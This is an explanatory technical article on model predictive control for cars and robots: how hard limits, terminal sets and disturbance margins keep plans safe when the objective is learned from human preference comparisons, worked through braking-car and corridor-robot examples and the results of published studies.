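# Hard constraints and preference-learned objectives in the control of vehicles and robots

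## The parts of a controller with fixed limits and a learned goal

Many automated vehicles and robots decide how to move by solving an optimization problem several times a second. Software predicts where a sequence of commands would take the machine, scores the predicted motion with a function called the objective, and searches for the best-scoring motion that stays within fixed limits. Engineers long wrote the objective by hand, and many still do, but a growing body of work uses learning algorithms to fit it to human choices, such as how people drive or which of two recorded drives they prefer. Engineers usually still set the limits.

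### State, command, model and trajectory

For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead in its lane. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s².

The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the gap *d* to the stopped vehicle and the car's speed *v*. The command, which control engineers also call the input, is what the controller sets: here the acceleration *a*, negative for braking. A dynamics model turns the current state and command into the next state. With time steps of length Δt, the model for this car is

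dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − vₖΔt − ½aₖΔt²

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + aₖΔt

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model's general form as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where *x* is the state, *u* the command and *w* a disturbance such as a gust or a slippery patch. Applying the model repeatedly yields a trajectory, a sequence of states and commands that extends to the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller plans.

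*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated highway. Its state has five numbers (two for position, then heading, speed and steering angle), and its command has two (acceleration and steering). It plans over a horizon of 10 seconds, in 40 steps of a quarter of a second.

Three trajectories for the braking car are enough to show what the remaining parts do.

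| Plan | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2 m/s² from the start | Stops after 7.5 s, 3.75 m short of the vehicle |
| Late | Holds speed for 2.5 s, then 6 m/s² | Stops after 5 s, 3.75 m short of the vehicle |
| Too late | Holds speed for 3 s, then 6 m/s² | Hits the vehicle at about 6.7 m/s |

A constraint is a condition on the trajectory, conventionally written as a function that must not rise above zero. "No contact" becomes −d ≤ 0 at every step. This constraint rules out the third plan but doesn't help choose between the other two, which stop at the same spot.

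The objective determines that choice. A simple objective is w_a times the squared acceleration summed over the maneuver, which penalizes harsh braking, plus w_t times the seconds until the car stops, which penalizes time. The total is 30w_a + 7.5w_t for the gentle plan and 90w_a + 5w_t for the late plan, so the gentle plan has the lower total and is chosen whenever w_t is less than 24 times w_a. The driver's style affects the choice between these two plans only through the ratio of w_t to w_a. Control engineers minimize a cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) maximize a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

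### Limits and tastes

The car has four kinds of requirements. Physical limits describe what the machine can do: the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s², and the steering has a maximum angle and rate. Safety limits rule out certain outcomes, here hitting the stopped vehicle. Rules, such as a 60 km/h speed limit, come from outside the machine. Preferences cover smoothness, pace and the distance the car keeps from whatever is ahead. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) divides a planner in a similar way, with constraints for the physical and safety limits and a cost function that largely determines the driving style.

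Sorting requirements into fixed limits and learned goals takes judgment, because some limits that look physical are partly matters of prudence or comfort. Theiner and colleagues cap braking and cornering together because both draw on the same tire grip. They set the cap low partly to maintain traction and partly because their simple vehicle model loses accuracy in harder driving. Mo and colleagues limit sideways acceleration to 2.2 m/s², well below what ordinary tires can manage on a dry road.

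A designer can also put a requirement in the learned objective when it should be a fixed limit. One of the three simulated passengers in Mo and colleagues' study, "Zoey", enjoys speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, and then reacts with extreme displeasure. The controller treated sickness as one weighted term among several. After learning, with Zoey set to be highly prone to sickness, her sickness crossed the threshold in one of four test drives and stayed above it for 7.75 seconds. The average satisfaction score over the four drives fell from 0.746 to −33.250. Zoey's threshold was a limit, and a term in a smooth weighted sum can't reliably enforce a limit.

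Most tastes have no such threshold, and people recognize a good drive more easily than they can define one. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many industrial settings an explicit measure of desired performance is difficult or impossible to obtain, and an expert's qualitative verdict may be all there is. Even an engineer with a clear aim has to express it through weights, and *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is often no immediate relation between those parameters and how the system behaves.

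*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work the tuning takes. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, so that the reward would match an expert's preferences. Participants who saw a running score of their agreement with the expert changed the weights 44 times on average, and those without the score changed them 50 times. Software trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials for the group with the score and 20 percent for the group without it. These percentages are rough, because the groups had six and five members and the task is a toy problem. The amount of work is harder to dismiss, because driving involves more attributes than landing and people agree less about them.

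Hand-written driving objectives have gone wrong in more basic ways. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving to compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher. For example, if a reward function gives one point per meter and deducts 100 for a collision, a one-kilometer trip that ends in a crash at the midpoint scores 400, and the parked car scores zero. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each function would favor not driving at all. All nine tolerated crashes at least as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. These were research prototypes, including one from a racing game,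 and none had controlled cars on public roads. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward functions by trial and error.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company had found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla replaced its modular code with a network trained end to end.

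Learning from comparisons means that people don't have to state the weights as numbers. If a passenger prefers the gentle stop to the late one, then w_t is probably less than 24 times w_a for that passenger, who need not have heard of either weight. Enough such answers determine the objective, but collecting them takes people's time.

The rewards that favor crashing also show why engineers keep some requirements out of the objective. In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh a collision. A hard constraint prevents this because every accepted plan must satisfy it, even if doing so lowers the plan's score on the objective. The controller still needs an objective, because a parked car satisfies all the listed limits without making progress.

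### Three levels of constraint

Not every constraint is hard. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey covering control theory and reinforcement learning, distinguishes three levels of safety by how strictly a system keeps to a constraint.

At the lowest level, the controller only encourages compliance. A soft constraint replaces the condition c ≤ 0 with c ≤ ε, where ε is the size of the violation, and adds a penalty to the objective that grows with ε. Suppose the car should stop at least 5 m from the vehicle ahead, and the gentle plan stops 1.25 m too close. Braking slightly harder, at 2.05 m/s², would meet the requirement, but the optimizer will choose it only if the penalty is large enough. Brunke and colleagues also place at this level methods that cap only the expected total of violations over a trajectory. Individual runs can exceed such a cap even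 when the average stays within it.

The middle level is probabilistic, meaning the condition must hold with at least a chosen probability *p*. The late plan counts on the full 6 m/s² of braking, but it avoids a collision as long as the brakes deliver more than 5 m/s². With *p* set at 0.99, the plan is acceptable if the chance of getting that much braking is at least 99 percent. Brunke and colleagues state the condition separately for each time step, so a 1 percent allowance at each of 40 steps permits up to a 40 percent chance of at least one violation. In a braking maneuver, failures at different steps would mostly coincide, so the real figure would be far lower.

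At the top level, the system satisfies the condition at every step, for every disturbance that the problem statement allows. If the engineer assumes that the brakes always deliver between 5.5 and 6 m/s², the late plan meets this standard. On an icy road where the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², the same plan hits the stopped vehicle at about 9.5 m/s. The gentle plan, which never brakes harder than 2 m/s², still stops in time. The mathematics is still correct in the icy case, but the assumption about the brakes is false. Brunke and colleagues note in their survey that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem.

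A planner enforces a hard constraint on the states it predicts, while the top level in the survey concerns the states the machine actually reaches. Predicted and actual states can differ because of model error, so a hard constraint in the planner does not by itself guarantee that the vehicle will satisfy it on the road.

Real designs mix hard and soft constraints. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on commands are typically hard while limits on states may be soft, and Mo and colleagues' car largely fits this pattern. Its planner has hard limits on steering, acceleration, speed and the car's position within the edges of the road. Collision risk is a penalty that starts when the predicted time to collision drops below 5 seconds. The penalty's weight is fixed, so passengers' feedback cannot reduce it. However, collision avoidance, the most serious requirement, is still a soft constraint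 in the planner, so Mo and colleagues added a separate safety check.

### Three ways to join limits to a learned objective

The first arrangement puts the fixed limits and the learned goal in one optimizer. Krupa and colleagues fit a function σ to human comparisons of trajectories. At each step, the optimizer finds the trajectory with the smallest σ that starts at the current state, follows the dynamics model, respects the limits on states and commands, and ends in a prescribed set of states. The optimizer cannot choose a trajectory that violates the limits, however low that trajectory's σ is. For the braking car, it can spread the braking over the whole 60 m if the learned weights favor comfort.

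The second arrangement leaves the learned part unchanged and filters its output. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) contrasts methods that build safety into training with filters of this kind, which modify unsafe commands while the robot is running. Suppose a learned controller would hold 15 m/s for too long. Stopping from that speed at the full braking rate of 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m. A filter that intervenes only when it must will pass the learned command through until the gap is down to about that distance, and then brake fully. The car stops in time, but the filter has no access to the passenger's preferences, so it brakes harder than a passenger who values comfort would choose.

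In the third arrangement, a planner generates many candidate trajectories, a screen removes any that break a limit, and a learned ranking picks from the rest. Of the three plans in the table, the screen removes the one that collides, and the ranking chooses between the gentle plan and the late one. The chosen plan can be no better than the best candidate. If every candidate breaks a limit, none are left to rank, and the system needs a fallback behavior prepared in advance.

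A single vehicle can combine these. Mo and colleagues optimize a plan with learned weights under hard motion limits. A supervisor then checks the first 1.5 seconds of the plan for collisions and road edges. If the check fails, the supervisor tries a fixed list of constant commands and uses the passing command that least disturbs the car's speed and heading. It intervened on 1.621 percent of control steps during learning, and the full system had no collisions in 3,492 simulated episodes. Mo and colleagues do not call this a guarantee, because the check relies on predictions of what other drivers will do.

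Commercial systems are harder to classify from outside. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its learned driving model generates. The company's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer could be a filter or a screen, because the post doesn't specify what happens to a rejected trajectory. The post also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so a component that checks fixed limits can itself be partly learned.

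Much of the theory about limits comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans over a short horizon, applies the first command and plans again. *Towards Scalable Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, Kim's (2026) doctoral thesis at Berkeley, reports that learned models have taken over perception, prediction and much of high-level planning in the industry, while MPC works beside the neural planner to enforce constraints, verify safety and supply fallback plans. Kim's evidence includes companies' own accounts and 2026 job advertisements in which Waymo, Zoox and others still asked for MPC expertise. This evidence makes it credible that the method is in use, but it reveals little about how much authority MPC has when it conflicts with the network.

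Kim is mainly concerned with computing time. The optimizer typically has tens of milliseconds per step, and the problem grows quickly with traffic. Five nearby vehicles with three plausible maneuvers each make 243 combinations. This pushes designers toward shorter horizons, simpler models and fewer constraints, each of which affects how much the limits guarantee. The objective comes from data and may rank trajectories in ways that nobody wrote down or checked, which raises the question of what fixed limits guarantee when the goal is learned.

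## How model predictive control keeps a system within its limits

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller checks each plan only as far as the horizon, but the machine has to stay within its limits after that too. MPC theory explains when a series of short plans will keep it there. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the method to a 1963 paper by A. Propoi. Computers were too slow for it at first. Chemical plants adopted it in the 1970s because their processes change slowly enough for an optimizer to keep up, and faster hardware and algorithms have since widened its use.

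### The problem solved at each step

At time t, the controller measures the state x(t) and solves this problem:

minimize J(x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_N)

subject to

x₀ = x(t)

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) for k = 0, …, N − 1

(xₖ, uₖ) ∈ Z for k = 0, …, N − 1

x_N ∈ X_f

J is the objective, f is the dynamics model and N is the number of steps in the horizon. The condition x₀ = x(t) starts the plan at the machine's current state. Z is the set of permitted combinations of state and command. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, these have a gap of at least zero, a speed between 0 and 15 m/s, and braking of at most 6 m/s². X_f is the terminal set, the states in which a plan may end.

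The widely used textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The state x is a single number, the distance from a target. Each step adds the command u to x, and u must lie between −1 and 1. The objective is half the sum of the squared distances and squared commands over a two-step horizon, and there is no terminal set.

Suppose the controller measures x = 1. The best plan is to apply −0.6 and then −0.2, taking the state to 0.4 and then 0.2. The controller applies −0.6 and discards the rest of the plan. At the next step, it measures x = 0.4 and solves the problem again. The best plan is now −0.24 followed by −0.08, so the controller applies −0.24 instead of the −0.2 it had planned. The plan changed without any disturbance because the horizon moved forward to include a step that the old plan ignored. MPC reacts to disturbances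 by planning again from each new measurement. If a disturbance had left the state at 0.5, the new plan would have started with −0.3.

MPC computes the best command only for the machine's current state. In principle, engineers could compute the best command for every possible state in advance and store the results in a table, but Rawlings and colleagues explain that this is rarely practical when the state has many components and the problem has constraints.

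### Why limits over the horizon are not enough

Suppose the braking car again starts 60 m away at 15 m/s. It plans in quarter-second steps over a one-second horizon, with no terminal set, and its objective gives the highest priority to holding speed.

While the gap is more than 15 m, a plan to hold speed for one second does not reach the stopped vehicle, so the collision constraint has no effect. After 3 seconds the gap is down to 15 m, and the plan first reaches the stopped vehicle. The car needs 18.75 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully now, it hits the vehicle at 6.7 m/s, as in the "too late" plan.

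The constraint still does not require full braking, because holding speed for one more second would bring the gap to exactly zero, which is allowed. The car therefore holds its speed for another quarter of a second, reducing the gap to 11.25 m. Full braking for one second covers 12 m, so every possible plan now breaks the constraint and the optimizer finds no solution, even though all the earlier plans satisfied every limit. At this speed, whenever the gap is between 12 m and 18.75 m, a permitted one-second plan exists although a collision is already unavoidable.

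A longer horizon would solve the problem here. The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 15 m/s. If the horizon is one step longer than that, 2.75 seconds, any permitted plan leaves the car still able to stop after the plan's first step. Grüne describes a general version, in which the designer lengthens the horizon until further steps no longer change the set of states that have a permitted plan. For most systems, verifying that the horizon is long enough is difficult, and longer horizons take more computing time.

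### The terminal set

The usual remedy is to keep the horizon short and restrict the last state of the plan. The car's plan must end with a gap of at least v²/12, the distance the car needs to stop from speed v when braking at 6 m/s².

With this condition, a plan to hold 15 m/s for the whole second must end at least 18.75 m from the stopped vehicle. Once the gap is below 33.75 m, every permitted plan includes some braking. The car executes only the first command of each plan, so if the objective favors speed, the optimizer can still delay the actual braking by putting it at the end of the plan, but only until the gap reaches 18.75 m. The car then holds 15 m/s for 2.75 seconds, brakes fully, and stops with the gap at zero. A designer would add a margin, but the one-second horizon no longer leads to a crash.

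The condition works because full braking keeps the car inside the terminal set. As the car slows, its gap and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, and once it has stopped, the brakes hold it there. Control engineers call a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set. A terminal set must be control invariant, and its states must also satisfy the other limits.

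Designers have some freedom in choosing the set. The simplest choice is a state of rest, which means that every plan for the car must end at a standstill. With a one-second horizon, the car could then plan only from speeds up to 6 m/s, because it cannot stop from a higher speed within a second. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, notes that larger terminal sets are preferable and that the largest safe set is ideal. The condition on v²/12 describes exactly that set for the car, since no command can prevent a collision if the car is any closer.

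Few systems have such a convenient formula. There is no simple description of the safe set for a car that can also steer, on a road with several moving vehicles. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), control-invariant sets are in general extremely hard to compute when the dynamics or the constraints are nonlinear. Engineers often have only an approximation, and if it is not invariant, the guarantee no longer holds. They can also let a plan miss the terminal set at a heavy penalty, in the hope that a later plan will reach it.

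### A permitted plan now means one at the next step

MPC with a suitable terminal set is recursively feasible, meaning that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Grüne credits a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues with the now-standard framework for such results. The proof is short and requires three assumptions.

- The model is exact, so the machine's next state is the one the plan predicted.
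- The limits Z and the terminal set X_f stay the same from one step to the next.
- For every state x in X_f there is a known command κ(x), the terminal action, that satisfies the limits and leads to another state in X_f.

Suppose the optimizer has found a permitted plan with commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) and states x₀, x₁, …, x_N. The controller applies u₀, and the machine moves to x₁. Now take the old plan, drop its first command and append the terminal action:

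u₁, u₂, …, u_(N−1), κ(x_N)

This new plan starts at x₁, the machine's current state. Its states up to x_N are those of the old plan, so they satisfy the limits. Because x_N is in the terminal set, the last command satisfies the limits and the plan ends in the terminal set. The new plan is therefore permitted, and the same argument applies at every later step.

For example, when the car's gap is 22.5 m, one permitted plan is to hold speed for a quarter of a second and then brake fully for three quarters of a second. The shifted plan keeps the three braking commands and adds a fourth.

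| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Command in old plan | Command in shifted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.50 | 15.0 | 18.75 | Hold speed | – |
| 0.25 | 18.75 | 15.0 | 18.75 | Brake | Brake |
| 0.50 | 15.19 | 13.5 | 15.19 | Brake | Brake |
| 0.75 | 12.00 | 12.0 | 12.00 | Brake | Brake |
| 1.00 | 9.19 | 10.5 | 9.19 | End of plan | Brake (appended) |
| 1.25 | 6.75 | 9.0 | 6.75 | – | End of plan |

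The controller can follow a different plan if the optimizer finds one that scores better than the shifted plan. In the proof, the shifted plan serves only to show that at least one permitted plan exists. In practice, the optimizer can also start its search from it. The guarantee holds only if a permitted plan exists when the controller starts. If the controller starts when the car is 10 m from the stopped vehicle and moving at 15 m/s, no permitted plan exists and the theorem does not apply.

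### Putting a learned objective into the problem

The proof does not use the objective J. It requires the old plan to satisfy the limits, but not to be optimal. Designers can therefore replace J with a function fitted to human choices, as Krupa and colleagues do with their learned function σ, and recursive feasibility still holds. It would hold even if the function represented the opposite of what people want. The car would then drive badly, but under the three assumptions it would not hit the stopped vehicle.

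Recent proofs also treat staying within the limits separately from reducing the cost. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) studies a controller that uses a dynamics model learned from data. Its terminal conditions require that the terminal action keep the state in the terminal set, that the action satisfy the limits, and that the cost fall by enough at each step. Only the last condition involves the objective. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control* (2024) allows general cost functions. It first proves recursive feasibility by shifting the previous plan, then analyzes the cost.

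The terminal set can also be learned. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) defines it as the states where a learned function is below a threshold, and uses a learned policy to choose the appended command. The same shifting argument applies, but it requires the set to be invariant under that policy. An error in the learned function or policy can therefore invalidate the guarantee, unlike an error in a learned objective.

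*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded motion to tune an MPC planner for a humanoid robot. The planner's limits keep the joints within their mechanical range and the feet a minimum distance apart. A foot on the ground must not slide, and its center of pressure must stay within the sole. During training, violating these limits only adds a penalty, because replaying recorded commands through an imperfect model can produce apparent violations that never happened. The deployed planner treats the limits as constraints. In simulation, the robot walked better and coped better with disturbances than it did with hand-tuned settings.

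Cai and colleagues' objective was learned from measured costs rather than human choices, but it has the same role in the optimization problem as a preference-learned objective. Their method also adjusts the dynamics model, which requires more care than adjusting the objective because the model determines which plans appear to satisfy the limits.

### Stability depends on the objective

People usually want a controller to bring the system to a target as well as keep it within limits. A car should settle in the middle of its lane, and a robot arm should come to rest at its target. Control engineers call a target stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it.

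The standard proof of stability uses the shifted plan again, but this time it compares costs. Suppose J is the sum of a stage cost ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) for each step and a terminal cost V_f(x_N) for the last state. Dropping the first command removes ℓ(x₀, u₀) from the total. Appending the terminal action adds one stage cost and changes the terminal cost. If the terminal cost satisfies

V_f(f(x, κ(x))) − V_f(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ(x))

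for every x in the terminal set, then the appended step adds nothing overall. The shifted plan then costs at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) less than the old one, and the best new plan costs no more than the shifted plan. If ℓ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, the cost keeps falling until the state reaches the target or comes arbitrarily close to it.

A learned objective may not have this form. Consider a cart that must stay within 1 m of a marker and can move up to 1 m per step. If the learned objective scores movement highly, the best plan is to move back and forth, a full meter at every step. The cart stays within its limits but never settles. The equivalent on a road would be a car weaving within its lane. Krupa and colleagues acknowledge that their controller doesn't guarantee stability for a general σ. In their experiments, they fitted a quadratic function with its lowest value at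 the target. This satisfies the condition on the stage cost but doesn't by itself satisfy the one on the terminal cost.

Rawlings and colleagues treat a similar problem in chemical plants, where the controller may minimize operating cost rather than distance from a target. For some nonlinear systems, cycling is cheaper than any steady operation, so a controller that minimizes cost will move the plant away from a steady state that would otherwise be stable. They prove a weaker result that needs no such condition on the stage cost. If every plan must end at a chosen steady state, the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. This result could also apply to a learned stage cost that is continuous and has a lower bound. The controller would then do at least as well as steady operation by the learned measure, which is useful only if that measure reflects what people want.

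### Planning for disturbances

Everything so far assumes that the next state is exactly the predicted one. Rawlings and colleagues describe a system that MPC brings to its target from any starting point when there are no disturbances, but whose state grows without limit under a constant push, however small. Most systems are less fragile, though a push at the wrong moment can still take any of them to a state with no permitted plan.

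Robust MPC starts with a bound on the disturbance and plans so that the limits hold for every disturbance within that bound. A direct approach would check each plan against many possible sequences of disturbances, which in industrial problems can mean more than a million constraints. Tube MPC needs less computation because the optimizer plans a single trajectory, as if there were no disturbance. A simple correction then keeps the machine close to that trajectory. The designer works out in advance how far the machine can stray, and the region this defines around the trajectory is called the tube.

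For example, a delivery robot might have to stay within 0.5 m of a corridor's center line. At each step it can move sideways by up to 0.3 m, and uneven flooring pushes it by up to 0.1 m either way. If x is its position relative to the center line, u the commanded move and w the push, its next position is x + u + w. The numbers are scaled from an example by Rawlings and colleagues.

If the robot simply executes a fixed plan, the pushes can add up to 0.1 m per step. After five steps the possible error is 0.5 m, as large as the whole permitted distance. So the robot corrects half of its error at each step. Writing x̄ for the planned position and ū for the planned command, it applies

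u = ū − ½(x − x̄)

The error e = x − x̄ then becomes ½e + w at each step. If every push is 0.1 m in the same direction, the error grows from 0.1 m to 0.15 m, then 0.175 m, and so on, but never exceeds 0.2 m.

The designer now tightens the position limit by this amount, so the planned position must stay within 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m of the center line. The correction can use up to half of 0.2 m, so the planned command may be at most 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 m. If the plan satisfies these tighter limits, the robot satisfies the original ones under any floor disturbance within the bound. Each new plan continues from the planned position rather than the measured one, so disturbances do not affect the plan and the shifting proof applies as before, with any objective. The tighter limits reduce the robot's permitted distance from the center line by 40 percent and its largest planned command by a third.

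The braking car needs a similar margin if its brakes deliver anywhere between 5.5 and 6 m/s². The designer plans for the weakest braking by replacing v²/12 in the terminal condition with v²/11. At 15 m/s this raises the required gap from 18.75 m to about 20.5 m.

The error is harder to bound for nonlinear systems. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* uses a tube whose radius follows the same pattern as the robot's error, with each step multiplying it by a factor below one and adding a constant. Rawlings and colleagues describe another method, in which a second MPC controller steers the machine back toward the planned trajectory. They suggest choosing the tightened limits by simulating many random disturbances, which gives very high confidence rather than a proof. Both results cover only disturbances that the designer's assumptions allow, and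 the textbook recommends separate fault detection and recovery procedures for the rest.

### Allowing a small chance of violation

Planning for the worst case can make a controller very cautious, especially when the worst case is rare. Stochastic MPC instead uses chance constraints, which apply the probabilistic level of safety to each predicted state. If the pushes on the corridor robot are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the error under the same correction settles to a standard deviation of about 0.058 m. A margin of 0.15 m then keeps the robot within its limits with 99 percent probability at each step.

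However, a normal distribution has no upper bound, so a large enough push would require a larger correction than the robot can make. Rawlings and colleagues therefore advise against chance constraints on commands, since a valve cannot be more than fully open. They also note that practical versions of stochastic MPC appear to need a bounded disturbance, and that relaxing the terminal condition can cause instability. The shifting argument is also weaker here, because an unlikely push can take the robot to a state from which the old plan no longer meets the required probability.

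In traffic, much of the uncertainty comes from what other drivers will do. Kim applies stochastic MPC to this problem, considering several possible maneuvers for each surrounding vehicle. To save computing time, a neural network predicts which collision constraints the optimizer can leave out. Kim derives conditions under which the resulting plan still satisfies every omitted constraint. Kim tested the method in urban driving scenes, using a simulator based on real traffic data.

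### When other road users change the limits

The recursive feasibility proof also assumes that the limits stay the same, but a car updates its collision constraints whenever its predictions change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that each terminal set must therefore be not only invariant but also compatible with the next, so that a plan ending in the old set can continue into the new one.

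*Uncertainty-Responsive Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Environments* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2025) examines the corresponding assumption for driving, that predictions only become more precise. Earlier proofs require the positions a car considers possible for another road user at a given future moment to include all those it later considers possible for that same moment. Sensor noise, communication delays or a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly can break this assumption.

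One model predictive controller holds some braking and acceleration in reserve. It normally drives in a comfortable mode with gentle limits and calculates how much the collision constraints could tighten before a plan within those limits is no longer guaranteed to exist. If new predictions tighten the constraints by more than that, it switches to a mode that allows harder braking and acceleration. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at no more than 3 m/s² in the comfortable mode, so it needs 37.5 m to stop. If a crate falls onto the road 25 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time in that mode, but braking at 6 m/s² stops it in 18.75 m.

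Quan and colleagues tested the method in a simulated highway scene built from recorded traffic. After 5.6 seconds, a vehicle in the left lane unexpectedly began to change lanes, which violated the usual assumption. The controller avoided a collision by switching from the comfortable mode to the next one. The test covered only one scenario, however. The method also depends on having enough braking in reserve. If the crate lands 15 m ahead, even the hardest mode cannot stop the car in time.

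## How the objective is learned from human choices

A preference-learned objective is learned from comparisons or demonstrations. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two trajectories. In a demonstration, a person drives the vehicle or moves the robot, and the learning software treats the recorded trajectory as chosen over everything else the machine could have done. The software handles both in nearly the same way, by looking for a cost function under which the recorded choices would have been likely.

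### From comparisons to a cost

People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual model predicts the probability of each choice. It assumes that the odds of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depend only on the difference between their costs. If σ is the cost and P is the probability that the person prefers A, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = σ(B) − σ(A)

Solving for P gives the logistic preference model:

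P = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(A) − σ(B)))

When the costs are equal, P is 50 percent. For the car braking behind a stopped vehicle, the gentle stop has a cost of 30w_a + 7.5w_t and the late stop has a cost of 90w_a + 5w_t. If a passenger's weights are w_a = 0.05 and w_t = 0.4, the costs are 4.5 and 6.5, and the model predicts the passenger will choose the gentle stop 88 percent of the time.

The learning software has to work backward from answers to weights. Krupa and colleagues choose the weights θ that minimize

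ρ‖θ‖² + (1/n) Σ [−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)]

where n is the number of comparisons and p is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B. The expression in brackets, the cross-entropy, is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. It is 0.13 if the passenger picks the gentle stop and 2.13 if the passenger picks the late one. The late stop has more braking and takes less time, so that surprising answer would push w_a down and w_t up.

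The term ρ‖θ‖² is a small penalty on large weights. If the passenger chooses the gentle stop every time, doubling both weights raises the predicted probability of that choice from 88 to 98 percent, and doubling them again brings it closer to 100. Because larger weights always fit these choices better, the weights would grow without limit if there were no penalty.

The fitted σ then replaces J in the MPC problem. Krupa and colleagues build their model from the difference between two separate scores, one for each trajectory, because an optimizer needs a score for a single trajectory to minimize. An ordinary classifier that takes both trajectories as input and returns a probability might predict choices just as well, but it wouldn't provide that score. According to their model, a person would like the permitted trajectory with the lowest σ at least as much as any other permitted trajectory.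 The model can't represent circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

People compare complete recorded runs, but the optimizer applies σ to plans, and the machine executes only the first step of each plan. So a cost that ranks recorded runs correctly may still produce poor runs.

### An experiment with masses and springs

Krupa and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of three masses connected by springs. The controller pushes on the two outer masses, with a force of at most 1 in either direction, and has to bring all three to rest at their target positions. The dataset came from 50 runs with random starting positions and randomly weighted controllers. These runs make 1,225 possible pairs, so most of the effort goes into asking people which run in a pair they prefer.

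No people took part, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. In the first study, whichever run had the lower value of a quadratic cost function was labeled as preferred. The learning software was not given the function's weights. It fitted a quadratic σ with 24 free parameters, so a perfect fit was possible.

| Comparisons | Choices predicted correctly in test pairs | Average cost of the resulting control (ideal = 1) |
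|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the controller's average cost was 1.3 percent above that of a controller with the true weights. Fitting took less than two seconds on a laptop. The accuracy figures are slightly inflated because Krupa and colleagues fitted 20 versions for each dataset size and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.

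Random weights predicted 82.6 percent of the choices, probably because the two runs in a pair usually had different starting positions. A run that starts close to the target has a low cost under almost any weights, so many of the choices were easy to predict. The objective fitted to 100 comparisons predicted choices slightly better than the one fitted to 60, but produced worse control.

The second study used a preference formula that no quadratic function can match exactly. The preferred run was the one that settled sooner, meaning the masses came close to their targets and stayed there. Ties went to the run with the smaller peak force. Krupa and colleagues removed the force limits to let the controller settle faster. They also repeated the study without the tie-break.

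| Comparisons | Test accuracy | Median steps to settle | Average peak force | Median steps, no tie-break | Average peak force, no tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 | 0.52 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 | 0.51 | 10 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 | 3.21 | 7 | 3.06 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 | 2.38 | 5 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 | 2.38 | 5 | 6.38 |

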